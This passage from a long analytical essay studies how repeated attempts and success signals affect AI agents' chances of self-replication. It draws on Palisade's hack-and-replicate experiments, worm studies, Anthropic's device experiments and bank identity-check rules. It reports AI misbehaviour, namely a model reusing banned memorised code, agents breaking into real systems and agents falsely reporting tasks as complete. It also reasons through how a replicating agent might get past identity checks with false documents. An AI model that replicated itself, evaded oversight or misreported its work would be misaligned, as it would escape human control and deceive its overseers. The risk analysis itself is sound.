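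Repeated failures are also evidence that the whole approach may not work. With b = 40% and p = 45%, five failures in a row raise the probability that the subtask is impossible from 40% to 93%. An agent should then try something different, which requires it to recognise that its strategy has failed. Kinniment and colleagues included this ability in their definition of autonomous replication and adaptation.

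### Terminal failure

Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the chance that it ends in terminal failure, which rules out further attempts. Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and the agent can try again. Harmless failures only postpone the outcome, so with unlimited attempts the agent succeeds with probability s/(s + h).

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (s = 0.2) and a 10% chance of terminal failure (h = 0.1), the chance of eventually succeeding can't exceed 67%, however many attempts are allowed. It is 55% with up to five attempts and 65% with up to ten, so most of the benefit comes from the first five. Without terminal failure, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of success.

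The limit depends only on the ratio of s to h. An agent with a 2% chance of success and a 1% chance of terminal failure also ends up at 67%, but more slowly. Caution therefore helps only if it reduces terminal failures by a larger factor than it reduces successes. To reach 95% with s = 0.2, the agent has to keep h to about 1%.

Accepting a false success also ends the search with the wrong result, so its probability on each attempt adds to that of terminal failure. In the earlier example with the imperfect verifier, 68% of accepted attempts were real successes. If a further 5% of all attempts end in terminal failure, the agent's eventual chance of success falls to 50%.

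An agent that has to keep operating faces such a risk repeatedly, even after it succeeds. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes this problem for systems that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings. If every step carries a fixed chance of an irreversible mistake, the system will eventually make one. With a 1% chance per step, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a mistake and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. Resetting after each attempt limits the damage to that attempt. Tests normally do this by giving the agent a fresh environment, but a real company is unlikely to erase its record of a suspicious customer.

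When mistakes are irreversible, the useful measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, p^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt does, rather than the chance that at least one succeeds. An agent that is 90% reliable is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises testers to choose the measure that matches the consequences of failure in the agent's real use. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) follows a similar rule. It counts a run as failed after one wrong action if nobody can undo that action, and allows further tries if the agent can recover safely.

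### When the agent cannot tell whether an attempt failed

Suppose an agent orders a server and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The agent should order again if the first order never went through, but if only the reply was lost, a second order means paying twice.

One precaution is to check whether the first order went through before placing another. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this in a simulated office system with deliberate faults, using a small Gemini model and 25 runs per condition. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent that simply retried completed the task in 64% of runs and duplicated an action in 72%. When a program checked the system's state before each retry, the agent completed the task in every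 run but still duplicated an action in 20%.

In a separate comparison, the agent succeeded about 58% of the time when it retried without checking, about 72% when it checked and then retried, and about 80% when it checked but never retried. The study is too small to show that retries did harm, but it suggests that most of the gain came from checking. The action had often already succeeded, and the agent only had to find that out.

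Checking works less well when the first request is still under way. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that when a search finds no trace of an action, the action may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded without the record appearing yet. In the last two cases, a retry creates a duplicate. They consider a retry justified only if the agent has proof that the original request can no longer take effect, or if the service guarantees that a repeat will have no additional effect. Some services give this guarantee through an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If the same label arrives twice, the service carries out the request only once.

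*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured the difference on a much larger scale, with nine recent models and 25,930 simulated episodes. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they created a duplicate in just 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still in progress, they created a duplicate in 56% of episodes, because they checked before it had finished and then retried.

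Li proves that better checking alone cannot solve this. If the provider never received one order and will complete another in three hours, every check gives the same result for both until then. An agent that always replaces a lost order within an hour will also replace the delayed one and end up with two servers. It can avoid this only if it knows how long an order may remain pending, or if the provider recognises repeated orders.

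Waiting worked well when the delay was short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking completed 99% of episodes without a duplicate. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even a program that assumed a limit of one hour completed only 84% this way, and an average episode took about 50 minutes. Programs that used idempotency keys completed 92% to 94% without a duplicate, in a minute or two.

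The models duplicated 13% of actions when they could not check whether they had already gone through, compared with roughly 30% when they could. The rate was lower without a check because the models then usually asked a human operator, an option that an agent replicating on its own would not have. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

How much a duplicate matters depends on the subtask. A second copy of a file does no harm, while a second server wastes money. A second application to a bank might raise suspicion, so retrying after a harmless failure could cause a terminal one.

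### Deadlines and limited attempts

An agent can make only as many attempts as fit into the time it has. Suppose it has 30 days to complete a subtask with a 30% chance of success per attempt. If it learns each result within ten minutes, it can make thousands of attempts and is practically certain to succeed, provided the other assumptions hold. If each result takes ten days, it can make three attempts and has a 66% chance of success. If a result takes the whole month, it can make only one attempt and has a 30% chance.

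Making several attempts at once saves time, but the agent can't use the result of one to improve another, and all of them may share the same mistake. The agent could also run out of money while it still has time left.

A strict verifier can lower an agent's success rate when the agent has few attempts. Iyengar studied a software agent whose fixes had to pass a check by a language model. With only one attempt, the agent solved 32.5% of tasks without the check and 25.1% with it, because the check rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. Iyengar developed a planning method that skipped the check when there was one attempt, used a lenient check for two, and became stricter from four attempts on. Rejecting a correct result matters little when the agent can easily try again, but otherwise it can discard the only success the agent would have had.

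The planning method, SPLIT, estimates from a small trial how best to divide a budget between making attempts and checking them. Across several benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, its success rate on new tasks came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division chosen in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Stopping at the first accepted attempt saved 5% to 25% of the budget without reducing the success rate much.

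The method needs a trial in which someone already knows which attempts are correct. A developer can run such a trial, but an agent facing an unfamiliar provider would have to guess its own reliability and the verifier's error rates.

### Chains of subtasks

Replication requires a series of subtasks to all succeed, and repeated attempts may help with only some of them. A hypothetical chain might have four checkable stages, each with a 40% chance of success per attempt and up to five attempts, followed by a final stage with a 30% chance and only one attempt. Each of the first four stages has a 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%, chance of succeeding within five attempts. The chance that all four succeed is about 72%, and multiplying by 30% for the final stage gives about 22% for the whole chain.

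With a single attempt at every stage, the total would have been under 1% instead of 22%. But unlimited retries on the first four stages would raise it only to 30%, because the agent still has to pass the last stage at the first attempt. Doubling the reliability of the last stage to 60%, still with five attempts at each of the others, would raise the total from 22% to 43%.

The 72% for the first four stages assumes that the agent keeps its progress when an attempt fails. If any failure sent it back to the beginning, each run would succeed with probability 0.4^4, or 2.6%, and the chance of at least one success in five runs would be only 12%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this difference for multi-step reasoning in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*. An agent that keeps finished work can complete different steps on different attempts, so it doesn't need a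 single run in which every step succeeds.

Sharing attempts between stages also helps. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* gives a formula for the chance of completing a number of stages before a shared allowance of errors runs out. If the agent in the example can divide 20 attempts among the four stages as needed, instead of having five for each, its chance of completing all four rises from 72% to 98%. Even 12 shared attempts would give it a 77% chance, because it can use attempts left over from one stage on another that needs more. The agent can't move extra attempts to a stage that has its own limit, for example because a provider allows only a few applications.

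False acceptances are more serious in longer chains, because an agent that keeps a wrong result builds the later steps on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider a chain of N steps in which the agent has R attempts at each step, the verifier rejects each attempt with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of accepted results are wrong. They prove that the probability of completing the chain with every result correct is at least [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N. More attempts reduce ρ^R, the maximum chance of running out of attempts at a step, but do not reduce α.

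If 5% of accepted results at each of the four checkable stages were wrong and the agent could not repair them later, its chance of completing the whole chain would be only 24%, instead of 30%, even with unlimited retries. In a longer example from the same study, the agent must complete 100 steps with up to 12 attempts at each, and a verifier rejects half of all attempts. If one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong, the guaranteed chance of completing the chain correctly is over 95%, and the agent needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If one in 100 is wrong, the guarantee falls to about 36%, however many more attempts the agent is allowed.

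## Subtasks with clear signals: captured flags, running servers and working copies

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the designers hide a secret string of text, the flag, on a deliberately insecure system. The player, human or AI, has to break in, find the flag and submit it. The format comes from security competitions and suits automatic testing because a program can check an answer by comparing two strings.

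A long, random flag is practically impossible to guess. A flag of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 16^32, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values, so even a billion guesses have only about a 3 in 10^30 chance of including the right one. The false acceptance rate is therefore practically zero, and nearly every accepted attempt is a real success, even for an agent that finds the flag only once in a thousand attempts.

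Flags often follow a fixed format, so an agent can usually recognise one before submitting it. But the agent gets no feedback from the flag until the last step, so in a long exercise it depends on smaller signals along the way, such as a login that works or a file that opens.

### Shortcuts to the right answer

A flag proves that the agent has the string, but not how the agent got it. The agent might find the flag in a place the designers forgot to protect, or remember it from a published solution. Such a shortcut works just as well for an agent that only needs the flag, but it is a false acceptance for a tester who wants to know whether the agent could break into a different system.

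The security research firm Irregular found a related problem in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In one set of tests, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. It sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes supported a finding the model had already reached.

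The rules of those tests allowed this. In separate tests that explicitly banned memorised code, the model repeatedly reproduced it anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Cutting off the internet does not prevent this, because the model learned the code in training. These tests involved planted flaws rather than flags, but any test that scores only the final answer has the same weakness.

Agents can also go outside the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had said in its instructions that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world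 systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A successful login looks much the same on a real system as on a simulated one, so it accurately showed that the model had gained access, but not that it had reached the right system.

### More attempts and more targets

Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios on simulated networks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Counting a scenario as completed after a single success reasonably measures what an attacker who can easily retry could achieve, but it does not show how likely any one attempt is to work.

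The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks against software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic has restricted. If every flaw were equally hard to exploit and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one working attack 72% of the time for GLM-5.3 and 78% for Mythos. The real figures are probably lower, because some flaws are likely to be much harder to exploit than others.

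An attacker can also spread its attempts over many targets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues studied this with a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Traditional worms exploit weaknesses that their programmers chose in advance. Their worm uses an AI agent that devises a new attack for each machine and runs openly available models on the machines it has taken over.

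The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a success rate of about 37% for a full attack. At that rate, an average of 3.7 out of ten independent attacks on different machines would succeed, with a 99% chance of at least one success. The worm can therefore keep spreading even though most individual attacks fail.

Repeated failures on one well-defended machine probably have the same cause, so further attempts there may be useless. Moving to another machine avoids that problem unless the new machine has the same defence. An agent that needs only somewhere to run can use any suitable machine, whereas a capture-the-flag player has to get into one particular system.

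### From access to a working copy

A server that answers requests gives an agent almost as clear a signal as a flag. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Palisade Research ran more than 1,000 experiments on this part of replication. In the basic setup, one machine ran the agent and another ran a deliberately insecure web application. The agent had to take control of the second machine, copy a language model and the software it needed onto that machine, and get the copy running.

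The researchers tracked eight milestones. The first four covered the break-in: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in and confirming full control of the machine. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model server and getting an answer from it. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs (81%), GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%), the openly available Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33%), and Claude Opus 4 in 2 of 36 (6%). Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate to 15%, because it refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6's to 72%, because it refused in 4 of 40.

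The table shows how many runs reached each of the main stages, again excluding refusals.

| Model | Runs | Full control of the target | Weights transferred | Server started | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
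| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The Claude and GPT models nearly always gained control of the target, and most of their failures came later. Claude Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Claude Opus 4.5 transferred them much more often and started a server in 26 runs, but only six of those servers gave an answer. GPT-5.4 failed most often after transferring the weights but before starting the server.

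Qwen3.6-27B had more trouble with the break-in and failed to obtain login details in 20 of its 48 runs. The open models used one agent to break in and a second to do the copying, so that neither would run out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B lost many runs both during the break-in and at the handover to the second agent. It gained control in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15 of them.

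Palisade attributes most failures after the handover to an overfull context or slow file transfers, rather than to a lack of ability. A developer could fix both problems by allowing more context and time, so the results may understate what the models can do with better support. But an agent working alone would need the ability to notice these limits and work around them.

Almost all of the improvement over time came in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, already gained control of the target in every run. Its successors raised the share of working copies from 6% to 16% in November 2025 and 81% in February 2026 by getting better at transferring, installing and starting the model.

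### What repeated attempts could add

If Qwen3.6-27B could repeat the task under the same conditions, with a one-in-three chance of success each time, the ideal formula would give it a 70% chance of making at least one working copy in three attempts, 87% in five and 98% in ten. Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts took no longer, ten attempts in a row would take at most ten hours.

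These figures are an upper bound for an agent that starts again each time. The researchers began each run with a fresh target, but the owner of a real machine might notice a failed break-in and close off access. They also varied the agents' instructions between runs, so if some versions worked better than others, the average rate overstates what repeated attempts would achieve with one version chosen at random. A target with better defences might also defeat every attempt for the same reason.

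The formula also shows that a score of zero rules out little when attempts are easy to repeat. GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 3.5% per run. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one copy. If the true rate is zero, no number of attempts would help, and 85 runs are too few to distinguish these two cases. To show with the same confidence that 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing any copy, testers would need about 5,800 runs with no successes.

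### Copies of copies

One working copy does not show that replication can continue, so Palisade tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B could attack new machines and make further copies. After a successful run, the researchers saved the machine's state exactly as the agent had left it, started the next round from that state and gave the copy a new target.

The original produced a working copy in 9 of 47 runs (19%). The copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) in the second round and 6 of 94 (6%) in the third. All these counts exclude refusals. The weights are digital files, so a complete transfer leaves the model unchanged, but the installation around it can get worse because an agent built it.

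The targets also changed from round to round, so the rates do not isolate the effect of copying. Breaking in became easier, with the share of runs that gained full control rising from 64% to 94% and then 96%. But among those runs, the share that ended with a working copy fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%. In the third round, most of these failures came at the handover, where only 29 of the 90 agents that had gained control started a second agent.

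Because there were few successes, the 95% confidence intervals for the three rates are wide, at roughly 10% to 33%, 5% to 15%, and 3% to 13%. The first round may well have been more successful than the later two, but the difference between the later two rates, 9% and 6%, could easily be chance.

With one attempt per round, these rates would give about a 1 in 900 chance of completing all three rounds. With ten independent attempts per round, the chance rises to about 26%, because the agent keeps each working copy while it tries for the next. For the number of copies to grow, each copy has to produce more than one new copy on average before it stops running. At 6% per attempt, this would take about 16 attempts, so growth depends on how long a copy survives as well as on its skill.

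In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in three rounds, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and did not intervene after that. In each round, the agent broke into the next machine, copied its own weights and software there, and launched the copy, which carried on the work. This is the strictest test in the study because each copy had to do more than answer a request. It shows that such a chain is possible but does not measure how often one would succeed.

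All these results depend on weak targets, as Palisade acknowledges. Each application had one simple flaw and none of the monitoring or filtering that protects many real systems. It also stored login details for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do. The agents knew where the target was, and it had enough graphics processors and disk space to run the model. The researchers think that finding suitable, vulnerable machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

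An expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made a similar point about size. Conventional worms are small, but the files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data through a monitored company network would probably attract attention. These objections limit what the break-in results show about real systems. They matter less for the results on installing and starting a model, because an agent that rented a server legitimately would also have to do this.

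### Anthropic's experiments on cheap devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether replication could work without data centres, on poorly protected household devices such as television boxes. They tested parts of the process separately.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, got a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these ranged from small Nvidia boards to Macs and servers.

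The researchers also connected 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and split a 26-billion-parameter model called Gemma 4 across them. Together, the boxes could run the model, but extremely slowly, at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

Another experiment tested the whole copying cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent had to find each machine, transfer files to it and start a language model there. GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same family as GLM-5.3, was the only openly available model to complete the cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

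However, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on each target instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the test machines, so it ran on a separate server. Llama's reply confirmed that the installation had worked, but not that Llama could continue spreading. Shutting down the one server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the process, whereas a true replicator would not depend on a single server.

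The machines also accepted connections without a login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The software entrepreneur Gregory Kurtzer went further, saying that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed.

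The experiment shows that one model could transfer, install and start a model on machine after machine, though Kurtzer is right that the agent did not have to break in and did not copy itself. Several small models with the same open access failed, so the task was not trivial even with weak targets.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, but this would not solve the speed problem. They estimated that setting up a new copy at the speed of the television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma 4. In 30 days, one group of boxes could make 14 to 25 attempts with the smaller model but only four to ten with the larger one. The success signal would still be clear, but each attempt would take too long for the agent to retry freely.

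### Notes from one generation to the next

An agent with few attempts can benefit from what earlier agents learned. Zhou and Freeman had each copy of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for its successor. Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) reports that the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* says the rate had reached 84% by the fifth generation.

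At a 45% success rate, an agent needs eight independent attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. At 61% it needs five, and at 84% it needs three. On the television boxes, where each attempt takes 28 to 51 hours, eight attempts would take about 9 to 17 days and three about 4 to 6 days.

The notes could help because the agents could tell clearly what had worked. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the model learned from its own failures, which it could do only if it recognised them. An agent can check whether a model server answers, then either record the steps that led to success or warn its successor to try something else.

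If the signal were poor, some of an agent's notes would recommend methods that had failed. If 45% of attempts succeed, and the agent recognises 95% of successes but mistakes 30% of failures for successes, about 28% of its notes recommending a method would describe one that failed. Later copies might repeat the mistake and pass it on. An agent that misreads a bank's silence as approval could mislead its successors in the same way, and they might not find out for weeks.

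Infobae reports that the small model did no better when it could consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, because it could not formulate useful questions. The agent could detect that its setup had failed, but it also needed to find the cause, or at least describe the problem well enough for someone else to find it. Notes from earlier copies were more useful, perhaps because the agent could get advice from them without having to ask a question.

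### Clear signals on hard tasks

The best models in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests were better at obtaining computing power than at replicating onto it, even though success is about equally clear in both subtasks. A provider confirms that a server is ready, and a working copy answers a request.

One reason may be that installing a copy takes more steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. If an installation has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance of all of them succeeding is 36%. An agent can repeat a failed step if it can tell which one failed. But a server might fail to respond because of a damaged file, missing software or too little memory, and the lack of a response doesn't show which. The agent has to find more detailed evidence, such as error logs, and interpret it correctly.

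RepliBench requires the copy to repeat the task, which doubles the number of steps. In the 20-step example, the chance of completing both rounds without a mistake would be about 13%.

The institute's results are more than a year old, and newer models have narrowed this gap, at least on easy targets. Once Claude Opus 4.6 had control of a machine in Palisade's tests, it produced a working copy in 29 of 35 runs, or 83%. Wei argues that models improve fastest on tasks with quick and accurate checks. Installation fits that description, because developers can train a model on thousands of installations and score each one automatically. This could explain the improvement, but so could better general programming skills.

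## Identity checks that can be reversed later

Banks have to find out who their customers are. These know-your-customer checks are mainly meant to make money laundering and terrorist financing harder. An agent that has to pay for servers may need a bank account, so the check could stop it from replicating even if it can do all the technical work.

In the United States, any bank that must run an anti-money-laundering programme also needs a written procedure for identifying customers. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires banks to collect at least a name, an address, an identification number and, for a person, a date of birth. The bank must then verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It can examine a passport or driver's licence, or compare the customer's details with records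 from credit agencies, public databases or other banks. A company has to show that it exists, and for riskier accounts the bank may also look into the people who control it.

An AI agent has no date of birth or passport to give in an identity check. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents that handle money, points out that the rules for these checks assume a human account holder and leave it unclear who the customer is when an agent controls the account. Agents can already do much of an application for a financial product, but Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding* reports that the customer still has to step in to approve the use of their identity. An agent replicating on its own would have no such customer, so it would need a human accomplice or a false identity.

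The US bank rule does not cover cloud providers, which can ask for less proof of identity. RepliBench's simulated sign-up for Amazon's cloud service involved codes sent by email and text message. These codes confirm that an applicant controls an email address and a phone number, but not who the applicant is. The agent knows at once whether a code has worked. If the provider requires a bank card, though, the agent still depends on an account that a bank has checked.

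### RepliBench's simulated check

RepliBench asked agents to produce a selfie and a matching picture of an invented person's identity card that would satisfy a simple simulated system. All seven models failed, and the AI Security Institute reports that they often drew cards that were far too simple. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. But these failures seem to have had a common cause, so a model that can only draw crude cards will probably fail on further attempts too.

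In April 2025, the AI Security Institute expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after it ran the test. It does not appear to have published a score for the check since. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 names the check as one of RepliBench's tasks but does not give it a separate score. The report describes the 11 evaluations behind its overall trend as covering weights, computing power, replication and persistence, without mentioning money, so the check may not have been among them. In the report's results by domain, the top models were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, but those results do not show how the models did on the check. The institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 shows no newer result.

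Other published tests don't fill the gap. *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark for self-replication, runs entirely at the command line and covers copying and persistence, so its agents never have to prove an identity. The fact-checking outlet Dismislab tested whether AI tools would produce images of Bangladeshi identity cards, but not whether the images would pass an official check.

FinCEN (2024), the financial crime unit of the US Treasury, found in banks' reports that criminals had passed identity checks using false identities apparently made with generative AI, then used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. The models' failure in early 2025 therefore doesn't show that AI-made documents cannot work. But people ran these schemes, and the reports include only the fraud that banks noticed, so they give no success rate for people or for agents.

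### Why approval is provisional

The simulated check ends with a verdict, but a real bank may open an account before reaching one. US banks must collect the customer's basic details first, but they may verify them "within a reasonable time after the account is opened". Their procedures should cover how the customer can use the account in the meantime, when to close it if verification fails, and when to report the customer to the authorities. An agent with a new account might therefore be unable to tell whether it has passed the check or is still waiting for it. If the bank asks for more information, the request could be routine or a sign of doubt.

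Banks continue to scrutinize customers who have passed the identity check. In guidance on the identity rule, FinCEN and other US agencies note that banks must also report suspicious activity. According to the 2024 alert, banks often discovered AI-made documents when they re-reviewed the documents used to open an account, and they found others while investigating accounts with suspicious activity. In each case, the bank had a later chance to correct its mistaken approval.

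Suppose a bank approves 30% of an agent's applications, then has a 15% chance each month of discovering that the identity behind an approved account is false. If the agent needs an account for six months, an approved one has a 0.85^6, or 38%, chance of lasting that long. An agent that treated approval as success would therefore be wrong 62% of the time, and each application has about an 11% chance of producing an account that lasts. Further applications would bring more approvals, but each would be just as unreliable. The agent would have to wait six months to find out which accounts last.

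Refusals are also unreliable. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, a US standard for identity services used by federal agencies, allows automated document checks to reject up to 10% of genuine documents and accept up to 10% of false ones. It also mentions system outages and unclear photographs as reasons an applicant can fail. Banks do not have to follow this standard, but they face the same kinds of error. An agent that is refused may therefore abandon an approach for the wrong reason, or keep trying one that cannot work.

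### What institutions keep from applicants

A bank's most serious response to an application may be a report that the applicant never sees. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a US bank must report to FinCEN suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including attempted ones. It has 30 days from first noticing the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it still has to identify a suspect. Nobody at the bank may disclose the report or anything that would reveal its existence, even in response to a subpoena.

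The reporting rule does not require the bank to close the account, so the account could keep working normally after the bank has reported it. If reported and unreported accounts look the same to the customer, the customer can't tell from normal service whether the bank is suspicious. An agent could take a month of smooth payments as proof that its false identity had worked, then use the same approach again while the authorities were looking into the first account.

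British law has a similar effect. *Tipping off*, section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, makes it an offence for people in regulated businesses, such as banks, to reveal that someone has reported a suspicion, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* advises solicitors who have filed a report to consider whether they need to change how they deal with the client, which makes even an indirect hint less likely.

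The Court of Appeal first considered the scope of this offence in 2026, in the case of a solicitor who had told a client that investigators were looking into possible money laundering connected with a property purchase. According to Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*, the court upheld the conviction and held that prosecutors need not show actual harm to the investigation. It reasoned that a suspect who learns of an inquiry may destroy or alter evidence, or coordinate it with others. The offence therefore keeps suspects from getting feedback they could act on.

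Ordinary refusals can also be deliberately uninformative. NIST requires identity services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details matched official records. Suppose an applicant has to guess five details, each with four possible values. They would need at most four attempts if the service marked each detail right or wrong, but might need as many as 1,024 (4^5) if it only accepted or rejected the whole application.

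Identity services also make repeated attempts difficult. NIST requires them to protect against automated attacks and recommends that they monitor how often applications arrive and whether several come from the same device. They may also compare an applicant's face with those of existing users, which can reveal a second application under another name. Attempts are therefore not independent. A failure can make the next attempt less likely to succeed, or become a terminal failure if the service refuses further applications.

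Such measures can also shut out honest people, so NIST requires a way for applicants to challenge a failed check. It recommends that people who fail a remote fraud check get access to a trained referee, who must receive a summary of what went wrong. Honest applicants can then clear up a mistake, but an agent with a false identity would face closer inspection by someone who knew why its first attempt had failed.

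UK customers recently gained a right to more feedback when a bank closes their account, but with exceptions that matter here. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) explains that the payment regulations previously didn't require banks to give a reason. For open-ended contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must normally give 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand the decision.

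However, a bank need not give any notice if it cannot carry out the customer checks that money-laundering law requires, if it suspects serious crime, or if the customer got the account only by giving false information. An agent that used a false identity might therefore lose its account without warning. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) notes that no exception covers a bank's concern for its reputation, so a customer dropped for that reason is entitled to an explanation.

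### Whether many providers mean many attempts

One objection is that an agent refused by one bank can apply to another. If each application had an independent 10% chance of approval, applying to ten banks would give a 65% chance of at least one approval. FinCEN finds that generative AI reduces the cost, time and resources criminals need to exploit identity checks, which strengthens this objection.

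But applications to different banks are not fully independent. A false document has the same flaws at every bank, and some banks buy their checks from outside companies, so two refusals may come from the same system. The US identity rule also allows banks to check references with other financial institutions and, under certain conditions, to rely on another institution's checks.

Banks are allowed to tell each other some of what they cannot tell the customer. The US reporting rule lets a bank share the facts behind a suspicion with another bank to prepare a joint report. Institutions can also share such facts through the 314(b) information-sharing programme, according to America's Credit Unions' *Keeping Secrets*. The British offence also has exceptions for certain disclosures between institutions.

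Even partial sharing of information between banks could greatly reduce the value of further applications. Suppose, for illustration, that the first application has a 10% chance of approval and each refusal halves the chance at the next bank. Ten applications would then give only a 19% chance of at least one approval, compared with 65% if refusals had no effect on later applications, and adding more would hardly raise it. The rules permit sharing in many cases but don't require it, and official sources do not report how often a refusal at one bank affects an application at another. Banks in different countries may share much less.

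Slow decisions also leave time for only a few applications one after another. An agent could apply to many banks at once, but FinCEN lists apparent coordination between similar accounts as a reason for banks to investigate further. If a bank reports the agent to the authorities, an investigation may also uncover its other accounts or the servers they pay for.

The agent might instead try to keep several accounts, so that losing one would not matter. If each approved account had an independent 38% chance of lasting six months, as in the earlier example, at least one of three would last that long 76% of the time. But if all three relied on the same kind of false document, whatever exposed one could expose the others, and the chance of keeping at least one might be close to 38%.

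The objection is therefore strongest when an agent needs one account for a short time and can apply to banks that share little information, because each refusal then does limited damage. An agent that needs an account for months gains much less from repeated applications, unless it finds a route that requires no identity check.

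## Earning money, where payment comes late and profit is hard to attribute

An agent that pays for its own servers needs an income for as long as its copies run. Suppose it edits videos for online clients. It learns within seconds that a finished file has uploaded, but the client may take days to accept or reject the video, and payment comes later still. The agent makes a profit only if it earns more than it spends, including the computing costs of rejected jobs. A refund or a reversed card payment can turn that profit into a loss weeks later.

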